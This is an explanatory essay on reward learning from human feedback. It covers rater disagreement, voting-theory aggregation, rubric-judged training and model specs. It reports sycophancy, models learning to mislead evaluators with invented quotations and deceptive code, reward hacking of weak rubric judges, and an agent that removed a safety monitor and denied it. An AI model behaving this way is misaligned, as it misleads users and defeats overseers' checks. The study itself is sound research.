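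In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave weight to cultural background. Jafari and colleagues infer that the disagreement is about values and that better measurement will not resolve it. Three people are enough to show that disagreement about values can occur, but part of the disagreement here may be about facts. Suppose one psychiatrist wants the model to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line and another wants it to keep the user talking. Both may be trying to save the user's life and disagree about which reply is more likely to do so. That question has an answer, but it is hard to obtain. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance.

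### Reward models on divided cases

If a reward model learned the split among raters, it would give two responses similar scores when raters were evenly divided. Zhang and colleagues tested whether standard reward models do this. One of their models learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on the better response, the model scored the two responses 1.57 points apart on average. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was still 1.34, and when most raters called the pair a tie, it was 0.86.

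A majority vote makes this hard to avoid, because a three-to-two split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label. Training on every individual verdict reduced the score gaps overall, but the models still scored pairs that divided the raters much like pairs they agreed on. A language model trained on these scores will therefore learn one side's preference about as strongly as one that everyone shares.

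### How one score combines many people

Even a reward model that fits its data perfectly has to combine the raters somehow. Suppose 100 people compare three summaries. Summary A mentions the spot in one reassuring sentence, B gives it a plain paragraph, and C gives it a page of statistics. Fifty-five people prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45 prefer B to C and C to A. Everyone judges every pair, without error:

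| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 110 | 0 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 145 | 0.53 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 45 | −0.99 |

A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, which makes it what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. Yet a Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into scores, puts B first. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores r satisfy

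$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a, b)$$

for every summary a, where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The right-hand side is the summary's total wins, divided by 100. The scores have to reproduce these totals but not the result of any one pairing, so the summary with the most wins gets the highest score. B has the most because everyone prefers it to C. The fitted scores imply that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do.

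Ranking candidates by total wins is an old voting rule called the Borda count. It is not obviously wrong here, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of 45 people. But the result depends on C, which nobody prefers to B. If engineers had left C out, A would have won. In preference training, the alternatives are whatever responses the language model happened to write, so which of two good responses wins can depend on which bad ones were in the data.

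The connection with voting holds generally. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper proves that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the learned scores rank responses by their Borda count over all the contexts. Ranking responses by their average value across contexts could give a quite different order.

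Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and could tell them about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are too well off to qualify and find the information a nuisance, so its value to them is −1, while its value to the rest is 50. The average value of including it is 9.2, but 80 per cent of the feedback is against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

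The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. Carelessness does roughly this, so pooling works for careless raters. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. In the example with three summaries, the 55 people who like A best can pretend to prefer C to B. B then loses 55 wins over C and falls to 90, C rises to 100, and A wins with 110. One rater among thousands has little to gain from this, but an organised group could use it to change a model.

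### Distortion

The Pell Grant example shows that comparisons hide how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what this can cost. In their model, each person gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(λ(u(x) − u(y))). The number λ sets how reliably people choose the response they like better. The distortion of a training method f is

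$$\text{dist}(f) = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under } f}$$

A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the highest possible average satisfaction, while a method with a distortion of 3 achieves only a third of that for some population.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\lambda}}{1 - e^{-\lambda}}$$

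which is about 2.5 when λ is 5. The loss arises because the probability of choosing a response levels off as the preference gets stronger. With λ = 5, someone whose utilities for two responses differ by 0.5 picks the better one 92 per cent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 1 picks it 99 per cent of the time. The second person cares twice as much but has hardly any more influence on the pooled data.

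Standard preference training does worse than this limit. When λ is large, its distortion is at least about λ, which is twice the limit, and direct preference optimisation has the same distortion. Developers also keep the trained policy close to the starting one, and under that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with λ. These results describe the worst possible population, so they don't measure how badly a typical model serves its users. They also assume that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, which no comparison can establish.

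### Alternatives to a single score

Engineers have several alternatives to pooling raters' labels, and the best one depends on why the raters disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or many individual ones, which can help engineers decide whether to pool the labels.

A reward model can predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They then tested reward models on prompts known to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of the prompts. A model that predicted a range did so for 13 per cent when the low end of the range was used as the score.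 Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers to harmless questions fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

Somebody still has to choose which part of the range to use. The low end suits a dangerous request, because it lets a few strong objections outweigh general approval. On a political question, the same rule would give a veto to whoever objects most strongly. A wide range may also come from either conflicting values or raters who answered at random, and you can't tell which from the range alone.

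Developers can instead fit separate reward models for groups or individuals. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a 2025 statement, OpenAI argued for some variety because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and no single default could suit them all. Many comparisons from one person would also show how strongly that person feels, which pooled comparisons hide. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a personal model makes sense only if the person has stable preferences to learn. It is also unclear whether a model should follow every preference it could learn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset meant to capture preferences that standard collection misses, explicitly declines to recommend that models do so.

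Some group methods end with a single policy, such as one that does as well as possible for the worst-off group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects that such a method may still reduce several acceptable answers to one. The method also requires developers to decide which groups count.

A third approach is to choose the voting rule openly. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, treats training as a game in which two players each pick a response and the payoff is the margin by which raters prefer one to the other. It looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. With the three summaries, both players would pick A, the Condorcet winner. If the majority's preferences formed a cycle, the policy would choose at random among several responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves about the lowest distortion possible, with or without a limit on how far the policy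 can move.

But under this rule, 45 of the 100 people get the summary they like least. Low distortion is a guarantee about average utility, which can be high even when a minority does badly. Researchers have begun to look for guarantees that cover each group, as in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). The comparisons don't determine whether A or B is the right choice, so whoever picks the rule is making a judgement about fairness.

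### Sycophancy

Disagreement among raters is at least visible in their labels, but a mistake they all make looks like consensus, and no voting rule will correct it.

The best-studied mistake of this kind is to reward sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false or unwise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on comparisons makes it worse. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. When training changes the policy only a little, sycophancy increases if the agreeing responses have the higher average reward. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens exactly when

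$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}\right] > 0$$

where the average runs over pairs with one response of each kind. It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose they compare one correction with ten agreeing responses, and 55 per cent of them prefer the agreeing response in nine of the pairs. If only 5 per cent prefer it in the tenth, perhaps because that response is absurd, the average is negative and the reward model will favour correction overall.

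Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added a wrong suggestion from the user. They had a language model write 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, so the reward models favoured the truth more often than not. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

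Raters may reward agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's error. Based on the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they have not tested this.

### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

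OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In the company's early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating their effects, so the thumbs-up reward is a likely contributor but not the proven cause.

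Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. The user tests were very unlikely to catch the problem, because they relied on the same kind of judgement as the reward.

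*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later study, measured what users approve of. It tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case selected, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average.

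In three further experiments, 2,405 people read or chatted with an AI that either endorsed or criticised their side of a conflict. In the live-chat experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own. Afterwards, those with the endorsing AI were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated the quality of endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher and trusted them more. They rated the two kinds of reply as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026), so they may not have recognised the flattery. A model trained on these quality ratings would learn to endorse people more.

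### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Sycophantic replies appeal to a person's feelings about themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on feedback also makes a model better at passing off wrong answers in general. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The correct answers about the stories came from people who had read them without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests per program determined whether the code was correct.

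For the story questions, the researchers trained the model on one of two reward models. One predicted people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was a general one built from users' votes on chatbots. For programming, they had found that people checking code tend to write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the story answers, with three minutes and the full story for each. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes each and the chance to run them. Training barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes:

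| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specific reward model, evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. They used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so reduced effort doesn't explain their mistakes. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. When the researchers trained on correctness instead, the models improved and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

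In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on whether this is evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, as many researchers had taken it to be. They found that the code cut the stories so short during training that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87 per cent of the questions. The reward models were not given the stories at all. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers, so training could reinforce only persuasion.

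Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Wen's team replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

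This reply is partly persuasive. The hospital's doctors will not read all forty pages, and a reward model trained on their choices can't reward what they never checked. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the shortened stories. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, for which the cuts affected about a third of the problems. The original results are still evidence that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they are much weaker evidence of how often normal training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on users' ratings.

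### Mistakes without an answer key

Wen's team and Shapira's could tell when a person or a reward model had favoured a wrong answer, because the stories, tests and factual questions had right answers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the flattery they studied is hard to check in this way. Their standard was the verdict of the Reddit community, whose members had read only the poster's side of the story. The finding that models are more lenient than the community compares two judgements and doesn't prove that the community was right, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid raters as the standard.

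Better evidence that the participants misjudged the replies is that the endorsing ones were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If participants would withdraw their high ratings after hearing that point of view, they were mistaken by their own standards. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had another standard in its published guidelines for how models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. Users knew what they enjoyed, but OpenAI was wrong to treat their enjoyment as a sign that the model was giving good advice.

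When there is no known answer, we can call a rater mistaken only if we can point to something they got wrong or did not know that would change their verdict. Doctors who chose the reassuring summary to raise attendance were mistaken if the hospital's records show that attendance fell, and most would presumably change their minds. A doctor who chose the same summary to spare patients a year of worry, and who already expected some of them to miss the scan, made no such mistake. Theories of idealised judgement address how much information and reflection to allow raters when asking whether their verdict would change.

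## Written criteria scored by a model

Written guidelines, like OpenAI's against sycophancy, can also supply the reward in training. People describe a good response in words, a language model judges each response against that description, and a program converts the judgments into a numerical reward.

Written criteria are attractive because people can inspect them, debate them and change them quickly. By contrast, a doctor who picks the better of two summaries may be unable to explain the choice, and nobody can find the reason by inspecting a reward model fitted to thousands of such choices. Written criteria still need interpreting, though, and during training the judge model interprets them many thousands of times without anyone checking.

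### Constitutional AI

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the approach in 2022 as constitutional AI. Their constitution was a list of general principles in ordinary English. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a post about an early version of the list, describes two phases of training. In the first, the model learned to criticise and rewrite its own responses using the principles and a few worked examples. In the second, an AI model used the principles to choose the most harmless of several outputs, and these choices replaced human ones in reinforcement learning.

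Suppose one principle is to prefer the response less likely to leave someone unaware of a health danger. In the first phase, the hospital's model might write a summary that omits the spot on the lung, find the omission by checking the summary against the principle, and add a sentence about the second scan. In the second phase, a judge would read two summaries and pick the one that mentions the scan. Training could then continue as it does with doctors' choices.

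Anthropic used no human data on harmlessness. In its own tests, the resulting model was more helpful and more harmless than one trained on human feedback, and it handled hostile prompts better without becoming evasive. People still wrote the principles, and the judge had learned what "harmless" means from human writing. When a principle is short, the judge relies heavily on that learned meaning. It might, for example, rate the reassuring summary as harmless because the summary spares the patient a year of worry.

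### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that gives reasons for its guidance. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls it a description of the company's vision for the values and behaviour of Claude, its language model. Like the earlier post, the document is titled *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote it mainly for Claude to read, list several Claude models among the authors, and thank reviewers from outside the company. It is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. It applies to the general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

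Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the text to generate training data, including material that helps a model learn what the constitution contains, conversations where it is relevant, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings are the closest of these to a reward, while the other kinds of data teach by example. In separate research, Anthropic has also trained models on documents that other models wrote, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is. The constitution is therefore partly a standard for scoring responses and partly material for models to learn from, but a list of the kinds of data does not show how much each contributes.

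OpenAI has published its equivalent, the Model Spec, since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company writes it. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and people from across the company's departments approve the final version. The public advises through feedback forms, published critiques and efforts to collect "democratic inputs", and OpenAI reports that it has made many changes as a result. It also found that people could often reach real consensus once they had written down a trade-off precisely enough to disagree about it. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes only from employees of one company.

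The Spec contains hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, defaults that they can override, and pairs of good and bad answers to difficult requests. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides the plan, and the bad one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models would still need such guidance. A capable model can often do without detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test. But people disagree about the right answer to the tobacco request, so somebody has to choose one.

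OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec and tests them against it, but calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". It is written mainly for people, and it leaves out the training recipes because these may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. Readers can therefore use the Spec to check a model's behaviour, but not to work out what reward a given response earned.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said it did this because models increasingly encounter situations their instructions do not address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the style rules, asked the public where it disagreed with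 the new balance, and began testing new training methods to teach the values. OpenAI admitted that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, it had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions of the Spec and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. Mowshowitz points out that few people would object to any of the five values, but the values often conflict, so a reader learns most from how the Spec settles the conflicts. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that in many of the new examples every consideration supports the same answer, which makes them a poor guide to hard cases because they don't show which consideration should take priority.

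Under a new passage in the Spec, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant facts or a chance to reconsider, and raise these points where appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made. This is a sensible rule for a conversation, but a judge grading the conversation would still have to estimate whether the model had raised the right points.

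### From principles to a score

An instruction like "Act with care" is too vague to settle whether a summary that leaves out the spot on the lung should fail, so for training, engineers often want something closer to an exam marking scheme, with separate criteria for each prompt. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no question.

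Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, give the usual way to turn the answers into a reward. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should not. The judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion describes the response and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

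$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A response earns the weight of every good thing it does and every bad thing it avoids. Dividing by the total puts the result between 0 and 1. The hospital might use four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every drug dose as the report does | +3 | Yes | Yes |
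| Mentions the spot on the lung and says that another scan is due in a year | +4 | No | Yes |
| Uses words a patient will understand | +1 | Yes | No |
| Contradicts the report | −2 | No | No |

The weights add up to 10, ignoring their signs. Summary A earns 3 for the doses, 1 for plain words and 2 for not contradicting the report, so its reward is 6/10, or 0.6. Summary B earns 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so its reward is 0.9. Training would therefore favour B. A blank summary would earn 0.2, because it doesn't contradict the report.

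The weights are still a judgement. If the scan had a weight of 1 and plain words a weight of 4, A would win by 0.9 to 0.6. But the hospital's doctors can see the weights and object to them.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write the rubric. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation. They used their judgement to decide what to include and how much weight to give it, and a second physician might have chosen differently. Experts also have to anticipate what a model will do, because a rubric that catches the faults in today's summaries may miss faults that appear only after a few hundred rounds of training.

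A language model can write rubrics much more cheaply. The rubrics in RubricHub, the collection Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, were generated automatically from reference responses. People choose the model, its instructions and the reference responses. If the reference summary omits the spot on the lung, the rubric probably will too, and a doctor may never have checked it.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the criteria in both collections. In their RubricHub sample, 90 per cent of the weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only about 9 per cent depends on the response being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench the shares are 76 and 23 per cent. The two sets cover different prompts, so the comparison does not prove that physicians are better at saying what to avoid, but it fits the idea that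 a rubric written from a model answer will mostly list what the answer contains.

Criteria can also come from comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics built to bring out the differences between candidate responses, and Mahmoud and colleagues cite methods that revise a rubric during training by comparing pairs of outputs. To learn from people, a hospital could collect doctors' choices between summaries, have a model propose criteria that would explain them, and keep the criteria that predict new choices. The criteria would then reflect the raters' preferences, including any errors they share. If the doctors had favoured reassurance, one criterion might be "describes the spot as nothing to worry about". An ordinary reward model would learn the same preference, but somebody could read the written criterion and remove it. Removing it would also be a human judgement, and would overrule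 the raters.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Suppose Summary A includes the sentence "Your doctor will talk to you about any follow-up." A careless judge might misapply the rubric and count this as meeting the criterion about the spot and the scan. A's reward would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, above B's 0.9, so training would now favour the summary that never mentions the spot, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

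Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate this fault from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They ran the training twice in each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B. Developers commonly use judges like GPT-4o-mini, partly because they are cheap.

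The researchers checked the results of the training with a panel of three more capable models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same responses against the same rubrics, and its grades were not used in training. Any gap between the judge's reward and the panel's reward therefore comes from how the graders applied the criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

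With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked how much of the newly earned reward was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps before, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

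N is 1 if the judge newly credits a criterion, and J is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 13, the rate is 65 per cent.

| | Weak judge, first to last measurement | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28% |

By the end, most of the new progress that the weak judge credited was not visible to any member of the panel. With the strong judge, the rate did not trend upward, but it never came near zero. In medicine with the weak judge, larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, behaved like the small one. Their rates started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

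The rate can rise without the model getting any better at exploiting the judge. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria by accident at every measurement, even if the model has learned nothing new. When real improvement slows, those accidents make up a larger share of the new credits. The widening gap between the two rewards is harder to explain this way.

HealthBench provided a check with different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the untrained model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 after 200 steps, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper's text says that the model lost 25 per cent of its gain, but the listed scores give 19 per cent.) The weak judge's own reward did not indicate that training should stop. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to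 that.

### Recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit that the whole panel refused, and used language models to explain and sort them. The judge treated a partly met criterion as fully met (36 per cent), credited something the response only implied (35 per cent), or accepted something on roughly the right subject (29 per cent).

In the hospital's case, a judge would make the first error by passing a summary that mentions the spot but not the second scan, the second by passing the sentence about "any follow-up", and the third by accepting the name of a drug where the rubric requires the dose. The largest category of error, at 33 per cent, was failing to enforce one half of a two-part criterion, even though the judge was instructed to give credit only if every part was met.

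The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general rather than the weaknesses of one model. One could infer that the hospital should split its second criterion into two, though they did not test this.

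### How good the panel is

Mahmoud and colleagues call the panel a stronger reference and say explicitly that it is not ground truth. When they call a credit "incorrect", they mean that three language models unanimously rejected it.

They did compare the graders with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed. They scored each grader by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies the passes and how well it identifies the failures. A perfect match scores 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, within the range of agreement between human experts in similar work. The strong judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

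Measured against the experts' labels, the strong judge was about as good as the panel and the weak judge was only 4 to 6 points worse, but the weak judge trailed by 9 points in medicine and 16 in science when measured against the panel. Disagreement among the experts may explain some of the difference, since it limits how well any grader can match them. The capable models may also share grading habits that the experts don't, and Mahmoud and colleagues say they cannot rule out shared failings. The expert labels also came from other rubrics and from responses by older models, so they are better evidence that the panel is competent in general than that its verdicts in this experiment were right.

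### The self-internalization gap

Grading every criterion with three frontier models at every measurement is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside grader. It relies on a model's ability to satisfy a rubric much better when it can read the rubric. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 when the researchers put the rubric in its instructions. Training never brought the score without the rubric close to 0.75.

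The self-internalization gap measures how far the model's ordinary behaviour is from its behaviour with the rubric in view. The researchers show the model a prompt x with its rubric C and collect ten responses. For each response o, they calculate how probable the same model finds it with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(o \mid x) - \ell(o \mid x, C)\,\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, Δ is ln 0.4 − ln 0.5, or about −0.22. Δ approaches zero as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. The negative of Δ estimates the KL divergence between the model's response distributions with and without the rubric.

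In all four runs the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. Across the three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping where the weak judge's reward was highest. The improvement is modest, but choosing the stopping point this way doesn't require the panel's scores.

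The target is the model's own behaviour when it can see the rubric, so the gap shows only whether the model is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria. If those criteria are wrong, a shrinking gap means the model is learning the wrong behaviour.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A third summary could satisfy all four of the hospital's criteria and then add three pages of general advice about lungs, some of it false. The advice would not contradict the report, which does not discuss these matters, so even a perfect judge would have to give the summary a reward of 1.0.

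To look for this fault, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. The three panel models judged the pairs twice. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86 per cent of prompts. Without it, and with instructions to rate the answers on general qualities, they preferred the untrained model on 78 per cent. The same judges had reversed their verdict on the same answers because they had a different text to apply. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were these:

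| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

After training, the model's answers averaged about 5,800 characters, up from 2,100. It satisfied 43 per cent of the criteria that reward including something, up from 28 per cent, and 50 per cent of the criteria for correctness and restraint, down from 52. The formula allows negative weights, but these rubrics had none. They rarely discouraged anything, and did so only by rewarding its absence.

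This mechanism is plausible. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way for it to be bloated or subtly false, so the easiest way to earn a higher reward is to add material. Mahmoud and colleagues call the evidence correlational, since they did not retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties. They also found that answers that met more of the "include this" criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Much of the extra error therefore seems to come from answers making more claims.

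The judges without a rubric also had written criteria. Their instructions listed conciseness and relevance as qualities to score, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are reasonable, but the faults they penalize closely match the ways the trained model had changed. A prompt that praised thoroughness might have produced a closer result. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain away, though it too is a language model's estimate.

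A stronger judge also reduced this fault but did not eliminate it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 38 per cent of comparisons against the model it started from. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, so chance may have affected the exact sizes of these differences.

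### Evidence that rubric rewards help

In the same experiments, training with the strong judge raised the HealthBench score by about half, from 0.214 to 0.319, on criteria that physicians wrote and the model had not trained on. Even the weak judge produced gains at first by the panel's standard, from 0.25 to 0.38 in medicine, but they later began to shrink.

Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier studies that breaking an instruction into items a judge can check separately has consistently worked better than using reward models that give a single score. In Anthropic's early tests of constitutional AI, written principles also did better than human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness, although the judge compared whole responses rather than checking them against separate criteria.

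Whether the HealthBench gain reflects better answers depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and about three-quarters of the weight in the physicians' rubrics rewards including something, so longer answers have an advantage there too. When the three panel models judged the HealthBench answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 407 (57 per cent) of the 718 cases where they had a preference. That is much closer than in the first comparison, and answers had lengthened less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. The overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, while completeness rose from 4.60 to 5.44 and factual correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36.

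Language models made all of these overall comparisons. Physicians could determine whether the trained model had become less accurate by counting the false claims in both sets of answers. They might still disagree about whether the fuller answers were worth the extra reading.

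## What could make a specification correct

The number of false claims in an answer doesn't depend on who counts them, but whether the answer is worth the extra reading may depend on what its readers think. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, doctors may prefer a summary because it is good, or it may be good because they prefer it.

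### Three ways to depend on judgement

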